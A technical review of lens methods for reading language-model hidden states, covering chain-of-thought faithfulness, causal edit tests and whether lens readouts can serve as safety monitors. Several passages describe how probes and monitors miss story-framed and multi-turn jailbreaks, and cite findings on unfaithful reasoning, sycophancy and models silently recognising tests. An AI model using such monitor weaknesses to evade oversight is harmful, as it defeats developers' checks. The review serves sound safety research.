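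Patchscopes can read answers that span several tokens because the model can continue writing. It also uses the model's own layers to decode the hidden state, so it can read information that the unembedding alone would miss. But if the state encodes "the capital of Australia" and not yet "Canberra", those layers could work out "Canberra" in the new prompt, and the reading would show an answer that the original run had not reached.

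Li and colleagues compared the logit lens with Patchscopes on 8,864 steps from three models. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at final layers. Whenever they disagreed at the middle layers, only Patchscopes had detected the answer. The researchers conclude that the logit lens is conservative, since it almost never detects an answer that Patchscopes misses.

However, the 75.6% agreement includes steps where neither method found an answer. If the lens rarely finds an answer at middle layers, these steps could make up most of the agreement, and the lens would rarely find an answer that Patchscopes missed. This is plausible because the lens's probabilities for the answer often rose sharply only near the last layer. The comparison is uninformative without the number of steps where both methods found the answer.

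Li and colleagues also describe their agreement scores as lower bounds, but this doesn't follow. The true agreement is higher than measured if the lens fails to detect an answer already stated in the text, but lower if it fails to detect one not yet stated.

### Whether the later steps matter

Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatches between the lens and the text into overlapping types. The largest type, which they call confabulated steps, accounts for 58.0% of all detections. They interpret these steps as text a model writes after it has settled on its answer.

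Their criterion is broader than that. A step qualifies if the two indicators disagree and the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02, so it would include one where the text has already stated the answer but the lens's probability stays near zero. About 85% of the confabulated steps come from responses in which the lens did not lead the text by two steps or more. The interpretation better fits a subset of 314 responses, in which the answer's average probability during these steps was 0.85 and the committed answer never changed.

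Two experiments tested whether these steps affect the answer. In the first, the researchers cut the reasoning at a confabulated step and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step in the same response, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. The gain over these nearby cuts was 8.0 points on ordering puzzles but about zero on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. The researchers had picked the step with the highest answer probability, so the result mainly shows that a lens can help identify when the text so far is enough to answer the question.

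The second experiment replaced the words of one step with words from another response and left the rest intact. Damaging a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero, while damaging a nearby or random step lowered it by 2.0 or 2.1 points. This difference supports the paper's claim that confabulated steps contribute less than others. But even random damage had little effect, so a model can evidently make up for the loss of most single steps. Neither experiment shows that the model would reach the same answer without any reasoning.

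The researchers also subtracted the answer's direction from the hidden states. This changed whether one 32-billion-parameter model answered correctly in 11 of 20 ProsQA cases. They tried several strengths and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. At high strength, some responses collapsed into repeated fragments of the answer word, so the subtraction did more than change the answer.

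### Evidence from reasoning models

Three of Li and colleagues' models learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and each has a Qwen2.5 counterpart of the same size. The reasoning models' agreement was 0.005 lower than their counterparts' at 7 billion parameters, 0.056 higher at 14 billion and 0.106 lower at 32 billion. The last difference shrinks to 0.012 without the doubtful MMLU-Pro result. These results therefore give no clear sign that this training makes the timing of the written reasoning more or less faithful.

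The best evidence on much larger models comes from probes. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. They used three methods to predict the final answer from the beginning of a response: they applied a probe to the hidden states, they stopped the model and made it choose an option, and they had a separate language model judge from the text whether the original model had committed to an answer.

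On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, well before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarized this by measuring how differently the accuracy of the probe and the text reader rose over the response. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's written steps tracked the answer less closely than DeepSeek-R1's, even on the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond.

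One result suggests that a lens could miss an answer that is decodable from the response as a whole. Linear probes that read a single token performed near chance at every layer and position, and only probes that combined many tokens worked. A lens also reads one token at a time. Searching many tokens, as Zahedi and colleagues did, helps only if the lens output for at least one of them favors the answer word.

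A model's early answer can also change by the end of its reasoning. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tests whether reasoning models take "some" to mean "some but not all", by cutting the reasoning at different points and asking for an answer. EXAONE-Deep used that interpretation in 61.5% of cases after 128 tokens but 17.9% at the end. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the figures were 64.1% and 11.5%. An early measurement would have mispredicted the final answer in many of these cases.

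*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) reports that when reasoning models write answers to quantitative questions, their attention gradually moves to later parts of the reasoning. This suggests that the answer draws on the text, although attention alone doesn't prove it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), however, finds that models sometimes give the right answer after reasoning that contains an error. It identifies directions associated with this recovery and applies the logit lens to them. The resulting words included "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B and "Wait" in a 32-billion-parameter version of R1. As with the probe directions, these readings describe a general tendency, not what a model represented at one point in a response.

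Direct lens readings of current reasoning models are still scarce. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies the Jacobian lens to Olmo-3 at two points as the model writes out additions: just before it uses a carried digit and just before it gives the result. The analysis covers 30 carries from 23 problems, chosen as clear cases for close inspection. It applies a lens fitted to the base model to all later versions, so differences between versions could be partly due to a poorer fit.

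In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Jacobian-lens features from Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 to identify unfaithful reasoning. Averaged over five datasets, its balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful responses) was 0.749 for Qwen3, compared with 0.655 for the best alternative. Training requires labeled examples of both faithful and unfaithful reasoning, and the result doesn't show when the answer became fixed. On one dataset, an ordinary probe at the middle token of the reasoning had a slightly higher AUROC than the full method (0.898 against 0.883).

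### Which tasks need the written steps

The most direct test, which requires no lens, is to compare accuracy with and without reasoning. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction from 65.4% to 89.6%, but made almost no difference to any model's judgments of social behavior. Li and colleagues tested five models on seven benchmarks and found an average accuracy of 27.0% without reasoning and 68.6% with it. On ProsQA, the graph task, the models got almost nothing right without reasoning and more than 94% with it.

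Together with the early readings, these results suggest that written steps matter most when a model has to combine several pieces of information in sequence. Ordering puzzles, graph search and hard science questions require this, while recalling a fact or making a familiar judgment usually doesn't. Multi-hop and serial questions fall in between, since the answer was readable early for about half of those Gemma-3-4B-it answered correctly.

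ProsQA remains puzzling because Li and colleagues report that the answer often appears in the lens output long before it appears in the text. A model that had settled the answer from the question alone should have been able to give it directly. The first few written steps may supply what was missing. Alternatively, the answer may appear early because it is an invented word, such as "wumpus", that the text mentions repeatedly. Applying the same lens to another invented word from the same problem would help distinguish these explanations.

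The study also claims that reasoning improves accuracy most where the text is least faithful about when the model settles on its answer, but this too depends on ProsQA. The correlation between agreement and the accuracy gained by reasoning was −0.42 across all benchmarks, but +0.09 without ProsQA.

The need for written steps also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues gave the same recall questions to DeepSeek-R1 and to smaller models trained on its outputs. At the start of the reasoning, the final answer could be decoded with high accuracy from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, but only with near-chance accuracy from the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion. A result from a small open model may therefore overstate how much a larger one relies on its written reasoning for the same question.

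## Testing whether the model uses what the lens reads

A lens can read a word from a hidden state even when that word has no effect on the model's answer. To test for an effect, researchers change the hidden state, rerun the later layers and compare the outputs. In a small open model, "Texas" was readable at two tokens of a question about Dallas. Replacing it with "California" at the first token usually changed the answer, but doing so at the second almost never did. Failed edits are harder to interpret than successful ones, because an edit in the wrong direction or at the wrong layer can leave the answer unchanged even when the model uses the information.

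### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

Contributions to the residual stream persist, so the lens can still read a word after the model has finished using it, or even if no later layer uses it. An attention head at a later token uses only some directions of the hidden states it attends to. If the lens reads a different direction, the head does not use the word. A head can also use a direction that corresponds to no word in the vocabulary, and the lens does not show that information.

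Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used what the Jacobian lens read in some tasks but not in others. They gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish without naming the language. With a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage or detect a switch to another language. They then replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the question's tokens. This made the model name the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, answer Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it.

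Continuing a Spanish text requires information about its language, so the model must have got that information from something other than the direction the lens reads. The result shows only that the model did not use the readable part of the representation for this task.

In the opposite case, the model continued passages whose lines were all about the same length. It put line breaks in roughly the right places, although the lens showed no numbers. An edit that changed counts in the forties to counts in the sixties did not move the breaks. When the model was asked for the line length, numbers became readable through the lens, and the same edit changed the answer from 46 to 65. The sycophancy experiments described earlier are closer to a safety problem. In those experiments, a user's opinion influenced the final answer several layers before the lens showed any preference.

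### Testing the lens as a whole

One can first test whether a lens generally relies on the same features of the hidden state as the model does. Belrose and colleagues developed a method for this called causal basis extraction:

1. Choose a direction v in the hidden states and erase it by replacing each state's component along v with the average component over many tokens.
2. Measure the direction's influence on the lens, defined as the average KL divergence between the lens's output before and after the erasure.
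3. Search for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on.
4. Erase each direction in the model itself, at every token at once, and measure how much the model's final output changes.
5. Compare the two sets of influences.

If v has length 1 and m is the average of h·v, the erased state and the influence on a function f, which can be either the lens or the rest of the model, are

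r(h, v) = h − (h·v)v + mv

influence(v) = average of KL(f(h)‖f(r(h, v)))

For example, if a state's component along v is 5 and the average is 2, the erasure moves the state back by 3 along v. Using the average instead of zero avoids the problem noted earlier with removing false induction heads.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the tuned lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. The model was also sensitive to directions that hardly affected the lens. Erasing even the least influential direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model uses information that the lens doesn't.

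Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B with 16 directions per layer, and added random directions as a control. Erasing the eight strongest directions changed the model's output by an average KL divergence of 0.39 to 0.48 on GPT-2 and 0.69 to 0.81 on Llama, depending on the lens. Erasing random directions changed it by only 0.002 to 0.007. The model therefore uses the directions that a lens depends on, and this was also true for the logit lens.

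The rank correlations were lower than the 0.89 in the original experiment. On GPT-2, they were 0.71 for the full tuned lens, 0.57 to 0.61 for the low-rank lenses and 0.40 for the logit lens. On Llama, every lens scored between 0.52 and 0.65, so the measure no longer distinguished good lenses from poor ones. Part of the drop may come from using fewer directions. Belrose and colleagues' procedure extracts as many directions as the hidden state has entries, and it's easier to rank strong directions above very weak ones than to order 16 strong ones.

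A direction can also be important to both the lens and the model but affect them differently. For instance, erasing it might make "dog" more likely in the lens and less likely in the model. Stimulus-response alignment tests for this. The stimulus S is the change in the lens's score for each word after an edit, and the response R is the change in the model's score. After subtracting the weighted average from each set of changes, the alignment is

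alignment = Σ w(v)S(v)R(v) / √(Σ w(v)S(v)² · Σ w(v)R(v)²)

where the sums run over every vocabulary item v and the weight w(v) is the model's original probability for it. A value of 1 means that the lens and the model changed in the same pattern, and −1 means that they changed in opposite patterns. As an invented example, let three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If an edit changes their logits by 1, 0 and −1 in the lens and by 0.5, 0.2 and −0.8 in the model, the alignment is 0.95.

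Belrose and colleagues measured this on Pythia 160M. They replaced the components along the ten directions most important to each lens with those from a randomly chosen text, one token at a time. Alignment was higher in later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. However, the edited directions differed between the lenses, so the difference in alignment may come partly from the choice of directions and not only from how well each lens predicts the effect of an edit.

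Both tests average over ordinary text, so a lens can do well on them even if the model doesn't use the word the lens shows at a particular token. A claim about a single reading therefore needs its own test.

### Copying a state and swapping a word

Activation patching, described earlier, works best with two prompts that differ in one word and line up token by token, such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. If copying one hidden state from the Oakland run to the same layer and token position in the Dallas run changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento, that state contains something that determines the answer. But patching copies the whole state, so it doesn't show which part of it changed the answer.

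A word swap is more specific. It removes the hidden state's component along the old word's direction o and adds a component along the new word's direction n:

h′ = h − (h·o)o + s|h·o|n

Both directions have length 1, and s scales how much of the new word's direction the swap adds. If the component along "Texas" is 2 and s is 4, the swap removes that component and adds 4 × 2 = 8 along "California".

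Gurnee and colleagues applied a similar edit at every token, exchanging the amounts of the two words. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

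The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly, not through an intermediate step. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate words took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the layers, which suggests that the model still had to work out the answer from them. Because the edits covered all tokens, these results don't show which token the model was using.

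### The two copies of Texas

Zahedi and colleagues edited one token at a time in Gemma-3-4B-it. The Jacobian lens showed "Texas" at the Dallas token from layer 6 and at the last token, "is", from layer 23. Nothing in a heatmap of the readings would suggest that one copy mattered more than the other.

They edited the U.S. and world-city questions described earlier, again using only those the model answered correctly. The table shows how often each edit produced the new state's or country's capital:

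| Edit | U.S. questions | World questions |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city token, Jacobian lens directions | 92% | 98% |
| The same swap with logit lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| Swap the city itself at the city token | 65% | 85% |
| Swap the state or country at the last token, best layer | 8% | 22% |

The 92% success rate comes from edits at layer 21 on 40 pairs of questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 100%. Copying the whole internal state worked equally often, and random edits never worked. At the Dallas token, swapping "Texas" for "California" was more effective than swapping "Dallas" for "Oakland", which suggests that the model uses the U.S. state from this position at later tokens, rather than the city's name.

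Copying whole hidden states from the Oakland run shows when information moves from the city token to the last token. Up to layer 24, copying the city token's state changed the answer, while copying the last token's state did not. From layer 25 onward, only copying the last token's state changed it. Zahedi and colleagues call this transition the handoff. By then, attention has moved this information to the last token. Editing the city token after the handoff has no effect on the answer because an edit affects only later layers, and these no longer depend on that token.

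The layer at which information about the country passes to later tokens depends on the prompt. In a list of examples ending in "Q: Russia / A:", replacing the hidden state at "Russia" with the one at "Japan" from an otherwise identical prompt changed the answer to "Tokyo" when the replacement was made at any layer up to 21. From layer 22 on, the answer stayed "Moscow".

Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy of "Texas" at the city token and not from the one at the last token. The evidence that it uses the copy at the city token is strong. It is less certain that it doesn't use the copy at the last token, because the model predicts its next word there. Adding a large amount of "California" at that token can make the model output "California", as happened on the Dallas question, and this may have hidden an effect on the capital. It would help to use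 weaker swaps and measure the margin of "Sacramento" over "Austin".

### Choosing a direction for the edit

The logit lens direction for a word is its column u in the unembedding. Moving the last token's hidden state along u raises the word's score directly, and the residual stream carries most of this change to the output. The Jacobian lens direction is Jᵀu, where J is the lens's matrix for that layer. Since J turns a small change δ in the hidden state into a change of about Jδ in the final vector, the word's score changes by

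u · Jδ = (Jᵀu) · δ

For a change of fixed size, this is largest when δ points along Jᵀu, so the Jacobian lens direction is the change that later layers, on average, most readily turn into the word. In the earlier invented two-entry example, the logit lens direction for "Texas" is (0, 1), but the Jacobian lens direction is (1.5, 1) because the later layers also convert the first entry into "Texas".

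Zahedi and colleagues compared the directions on questions about countries and capitals. Besides swaps, they used a "push", which adds a word's direction to a hidden state, scaled to the same length as that state.

| Edit | Logit lens direction | Jacobian lens direction |
|---|---|---|
| Push the last token toward another capital: first layer where at least 90% succeed | 7 | 28 |
| Swap the country at its own token: success at layer 20 | 2% | 73% |

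The logit lens direction works better for making the model output a particular word, while the Jacobian lens direction works better for changing the information that later tokens use. The two directions for the same word are nearly at right angles in the lower half of the model. Their average cosine similarity is 0.06 at layer 8 but reaches 0.79 at layer 33. This explains why the Jacobian lens push starts to work near the top, where it's almost the same edit as the logit lens push.

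Barez and colleagues describe the logit and tuned lenses as mainly decoding tools with little use for intervention. The push does use the logit lens to intervene, but it controls the output without showing how the model normally reaches it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the Italian model Minerva-7B, describes the Jacobian lens as more useful for reading than for editing. Its evidence on editing comes from only 25 prompts, and erasing a direction made the response worse for three of them.

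Results from one model may not carry over to another. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* repeats 11 types of experiment from Gurnee and colleagues' study, running the same code on three other models, and a different set of them succeeds on each model.

### Where a behavior is visible and where it can be changed

A lens might show a behavior most clearly in one part of the model while edits work best in another. Pettyjohn and colleagues found signs of this for toxic language. They used lenses to read attention heads and six kinds of location in each layer, including the inputs and outputs of attention and the MLP. For the heads, they took 200 toxic prompts and counted how many of the top 50 words at each head appeared on a list of toxic words. They subtracted a toxicity direction at the highest-scoring locations of each kind and used a separate classifier to score the toxicity of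 the text the edited model generated. To rule out edits that merely made the model incoherent, they allowed perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, to rise by at most 10%.

On Llama-3-8B, the MLP outputs showed the least toxicity under the lens, but editing them reduced the toxicity of the generated text the most, by 34%. This was 3.1 times the reduction from editing only attention heads, the method used in earlier work. The MLP inputs had high toxicity scores, but editing them made the text more toxic. Across the six kinds of location, the toxicity visible under the lens and the reduction in toxicity from editing had a rank correlation of −0.43.

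The correlation of −0.43 is weak evidence that visible locations are generally worse targets. It is based on six items and single runs, and a random ordering of six items would give −0.43 or lower about 21% of the time. The MLP outputs are a more useful finding, because in this case choosing targets by their lens readings would have missed the most effective one. The best targets also differed between models. Editing the inputs to attention worked best on GPT-2 but had almost no effect on Llama-3-8B.

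Lens readings helped to choose which attention heads to remove in the 8B model. Removing the 15 most toxic heads according to the recommended low-rank lens reduced toxicity by 16.7%, while removing 15 random heads slightly increased it. In the 70B model, the toxic words were spread over many more heads, and Pettyjohn and colleagues found that removing the flagged heads was no more effective than removing random ones.

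A lens also helped the researchers choose a layer to edit in the missing-fact experiment on Llama-3-8B described earlier. In a test with an especially strong edit, the layer they chose with the low-rank lens gave 61% of the largest possible gain in the correct answer's probability. The final layer, which they chose with the logit lens, gave 34%. A lens can therefore suggest where to intervene, but the researcher still has to try other locations.

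### Controls and failed edits

Each control rules out a different explanation for the result:

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A random direction, with an edit of equal size | Whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect |
| Another item's word | Whether the reading and the answer follow the particular word |
| Copying the whole hidden state | How much any edit at that layer and token could achieve |

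The random edit needs to match the real one in size, layer and token, since a large enough disturbance anywhere can change an answer. The second control for a reading is the wrong-answer baseline described earlier, while for an edit it is swapping in several different words to see whether the answer follows each one, as when "California" gives Sacramento and "Ohio" gives Columbus. Counting every changed answer as a success would be a weaker test, because the swap might only have disrupted the original answer.

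Copying the whole hidden state helps to interpret failed swaps. On antonym and English–French translation questions, Jacobian lens swaps at the word's own token succeeded in at most 1% of cases, but copying the state succeeded in 80% and 88%, respectively. The state contained the necessary information, but the lens's direction didn't capture it. The word "comfortable" first appeared in the Jacobian lens's top five at layer 23, after the handoff, so there was no layer where the word was both readable and still useful to change.

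Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in 192 trials. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of them, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Swaps failed more often when the original word was only weakly present in the readout. A failed swap may therefore mean that the edit was too weak or that the model stores the concept along another direction.

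If copying the whole state also fails, that state probably doesn't determine the answer on its own at that layer. Other tokens may carry the same information, which one can test by copying several states together. One can also check whether the model gives the intended answer when the new word appears in the prompt. If it doesn't, an edit can't be expected to produce that answer either.

An edit can change a model's answer indirectly. Gurnee and colleagues represented an intermediate concept by an average of hidden states and separated the part that the Jacobian lens could read from the rest. Swapping only the unreadable part still changed 28% of answers, but this dropped to 6% when they held the readable part at its original value throughout the later layers. Most of the unreadable part's apparent effect therefore came from later layers converting it back into a readable form.

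The same edits could test whether the model uses the early answers found in the chain-of-thought study, which included no interventions. Such tests need enough questions for a failure to be informative. If a swap fails in all 40 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence.

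## Deciding whether a readout can serve as a monitor

A monitor has to judge each input separately, and in normal use nearly all inputs are harmless. A detector that separates attacks from clean prompts well in an experiment can therefore still raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Google has deployed trained probes to detect misuse of Gemini, but the best-documented use of lenses by a developer is in audits, where someone can investigate what a readout suggests before drawing a conclusion.

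### Setting the threshold

The simplest way to set a threshold requires only clean inputs. The researcher chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, computes the score on clean inputs not used to fit the detector, and sets the threshold at the matching quantile. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 1% of these inputs exceed. The researcher then checks whether the rate holds on a second set of clean inputs.

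Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires many clean inputs. With 1,000 clean inputs, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the ten highest scores, and one set for 0.1% depends on only the highest. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean inputs, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean inputs with no false alarms.

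If labeled attacks are available, the threshold can also account for missed attacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds that minimized a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They set the thresholds on ordinary prompts that did not involve coding and tested them on coding prompts, so the test also measured how well a threshold carries over to different traffic.

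A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a good threshold exists, because it averages over all thresholds, including those with far too many false alarms. Suppose detector A scores 90% of attacks above every clean input but can't distinguish the other 10% from clean inputs. Its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. Detector B scores 5% of clean inputs above every attack and the other 95% below every attack, so its AUROC is also 0.95. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, detector A catches about 90% of attacks and detector B catches none.

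### How many alarms are real

Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are harmless. The detector flags 90 of the attacks and 999 of the harmless inputs, so only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

In general, if b is the share of inputs that are attacks, t the share of attacks caught and f the false-alarm rate, then

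share of alarms that are real = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Catching every attack would raise this share only from 8% to 9%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more:

| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The last two rows are optimistic, because raising the threshold to avoid false alarms usually means missing more attacks.

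In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to score whether Claude Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test. The score was the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words. A separate method, which turns hidden states into written descriptions, had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The lens score distinguished those 198 positions from a sample of 594 others with an AUROC of 0.853.

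If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 20% of the flagged positions. In the sample, this would give about 40 real alarms and 6 false ones, but over all 94,000 positions the same 40 real alarms would come with about 940 false ones. The flags are also an uncertain standard because they come from another interpretability method rather than from a known fact about the model.

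Whether a low share of real alarms is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Blocking 999 harmless requests to stop 90 attacks may be too disruptive, but sending all 1,089 flagged inputs to a slower check affects only 1.1% of traffic. If the slower check confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, 81 real alarms and about 50 false ones remain, so 62% are real. This calculation assumes that the readout and the slower check make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both react to the same harmless vocabulary.

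### Lessons from the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to use hidden states in a middle layer to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with language models that read the request and classify it. The table shows some of the error rates. The long prompts were mostly code, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. For the rewritten attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had turned each harmful request into part of a story.

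| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 38.5% |
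| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The first probe failed on long attacks because it averages its score over every token. A 100-token request is only 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes the average. Taking the highest score instead causes more false alarms on long prompts, because each additional token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If each harmless token had an independent one in 10,000 chance of exceeding it, a harmless prompt with 1,000 tokens would trigger an alarm 9.5% of the time, and one with 100,000 tokens almost always would.

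The probe chosen for further tests takes a weighted average of the scores in each window of ten tokens, with weights learned in training, and uses the highest average. It handled long prompts well even though the researchers had trained it only on shorter ones. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

A lens also produces a reading at every token, so a lens monitor involves the same choice unless it reads only where the model predicts a short answer, as the injection detectors described earlier do. If a monitor searches a whole document for "fake" or "injection", its threshold has to be set on clean documents of realistic length.

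Kramár and colleagues state that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but their main table shows a lower weighted error for Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Pro (2.21%) than for that probe (2.50%). However, running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model. They also combined the probe with Flash, using the probe for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to Flash. Sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

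### Baselines that a lens has to beat

A lens is worth running in a monitor only if it catches attacks that simpler methods miss at the same false-alarm rate. Each baseline tests a different reason for using one:

| Baseline | What it requires | If it matches the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | The model's final logits | The middle layers add nothing useful |
| A probe on one layer | Hidden states and labeled examples | Tracking words across layers adds nothing useful |
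| A distance measure on hidden states | Hidden states from clean inputs | Decoding into words isn't necessary for detection |
| A text classifier | Only the text | The monitored model's hidden states aren't necessary |

The baselines should get as much tuning as the lens. Park and colleagues computed an early-warning score from output logits, and a simple average of it over five tokens had an AUROC of 0.771. A logistic regression on 13 features of the same logits reached 0.826. If a lens is compared only with the simple average, its advantage could seem to come from the middle layers when it actually comes from a better classifier.

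An evaluation also needs to report results separately for each type of attack. Park and colleagues' rule for stopping replies early reduced the overall success rate of jailbreaks by two thirds, but on all four models it stopped none of the successful attacks that built up over several turns. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the success rate of attacks framed as fiction from 80% to zero. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the rule would work against any one type of attack.

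The distance measure from the injection experiments is a strong hidden-state baseline, since it equaled or outperformed the tuned lens on eight of nine tasks. The Gemini results suggest including a capable language model as well as a small classifier among the text-classifier baselines. Flash missed about half as many of the rewritten attacks as the chosen probe, perhaps because a model that reads the whole request can better recognize an intention that the story disguises.

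### Lenses, probes and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers then work out what each feature represents, usually by examining the texts that activate it most.

| | Lens | Probe | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | None for fitting | Examples of each concept | None for fitting, but features need interpretation |
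| Fitting cost | None for the logit lens, moderate for the others | Low once labels exist | High |
| What it can express | Words and word parts in the vocabulary | One chosen concept that the hidden state encodes | Many concepts, including some without a name |
| Typical failure | Misses unnamed states or shows irrelevant words | Learns features of the training examples that don't carry over | Combines separate concepts or receives a misleading label |

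A lens needs no labels, but this advantage matters less for monitoring than for exploration. Once developers know what to detect, they need labeled attacks anyway to measure the monitor's miss rate, and they can set some of those aside to train a probe.

Sparse autoencoders can represent much that a lens can't. Gurnee and colleagues tested which features in their own sparse autoencoders pointed mainly toward a few words under the Jacobian lens. At the layer where such features were most common, they made up about 15% of all features, not counting those that mainly predict the next word. Many of the others tracked details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation, and the lens gave unrelated words for them. This limitation matters less in a monitor for something like deception, which has several common names.

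The same study includes a small direct comparison of three readouts. An automated auditor based on Opus 4.6 assessed 18 claims about the model's internal states in six transcripts, such as whether the model had planned a rhyme in advance. The auditor could request readings at any token from the Jacobian lens, a sparse autoencoder or the method that writes descriptions. It did modestly better with the lens than with the sparse autoencoder on four claims and worse on one.

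The written descriptions scored much higher than the lens in two of the six cases. In one, the user wrote in English and the model answered in Russian. The claim was that the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, but the lens showed no Russian-specific words there. In the other, about reward hacking, the lens showed "reward" and "rejected", which were too vague to establish what the model had inferred. However, the researchers had taken the correct answers from earlier work that used the written descriptions, which favors that method.

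For a deployed alarm, I would use the lens to find out what to look for and then train a probe on labeled examples of it. The lens could still help explain an alarm to the person who reviews it.

### What deployment adds

Lenses and probes both need hidden states, so only the developer, or someone running an open model, can use them. Park and colleagues' output score needs only the log-probabilities of the chosen words, which a provider could supply without exposing the hidden states.

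The compute a lens needs depends on how many layers the monitor reads and whether it ranks words. Gurnee and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens as needing little compute because it takes one matrix multiplication per layer, but ranking words also requires scoring the whole vocabulary. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000, applying the matrix takes 67 million multiplications per token at each layer, and scoring the vocabulary takes another 1.05 billion. Doing both at all 80 layers would take about 89 billion, more than the roughly 70 billion the model itself needs to process the token.

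A monitor can avoid most of this computation by scoring only a fixed list of words. The total over the vocabulary cancels when the score is a difference between average log-probabilities, as it does with the margin. Scoring 100 words takes about 5.4 billion multiplications for all layers, or 68 million for one layer, compared with 8,192 for a linear probe on one layer.

Fine-tuning can change the readout as well as the accuracy of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues compared a production model with its base version on a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. At one word in the message, the Jacobian lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the production model but "pain", "now" and "feels" in the base model. An alarm calibrated on one version could therefore have very different error rates on the next, even with a newly fitted lens. The developer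 should recompute the alarm's threshold on clean inputs after every update and whenever the kinds of requests change.

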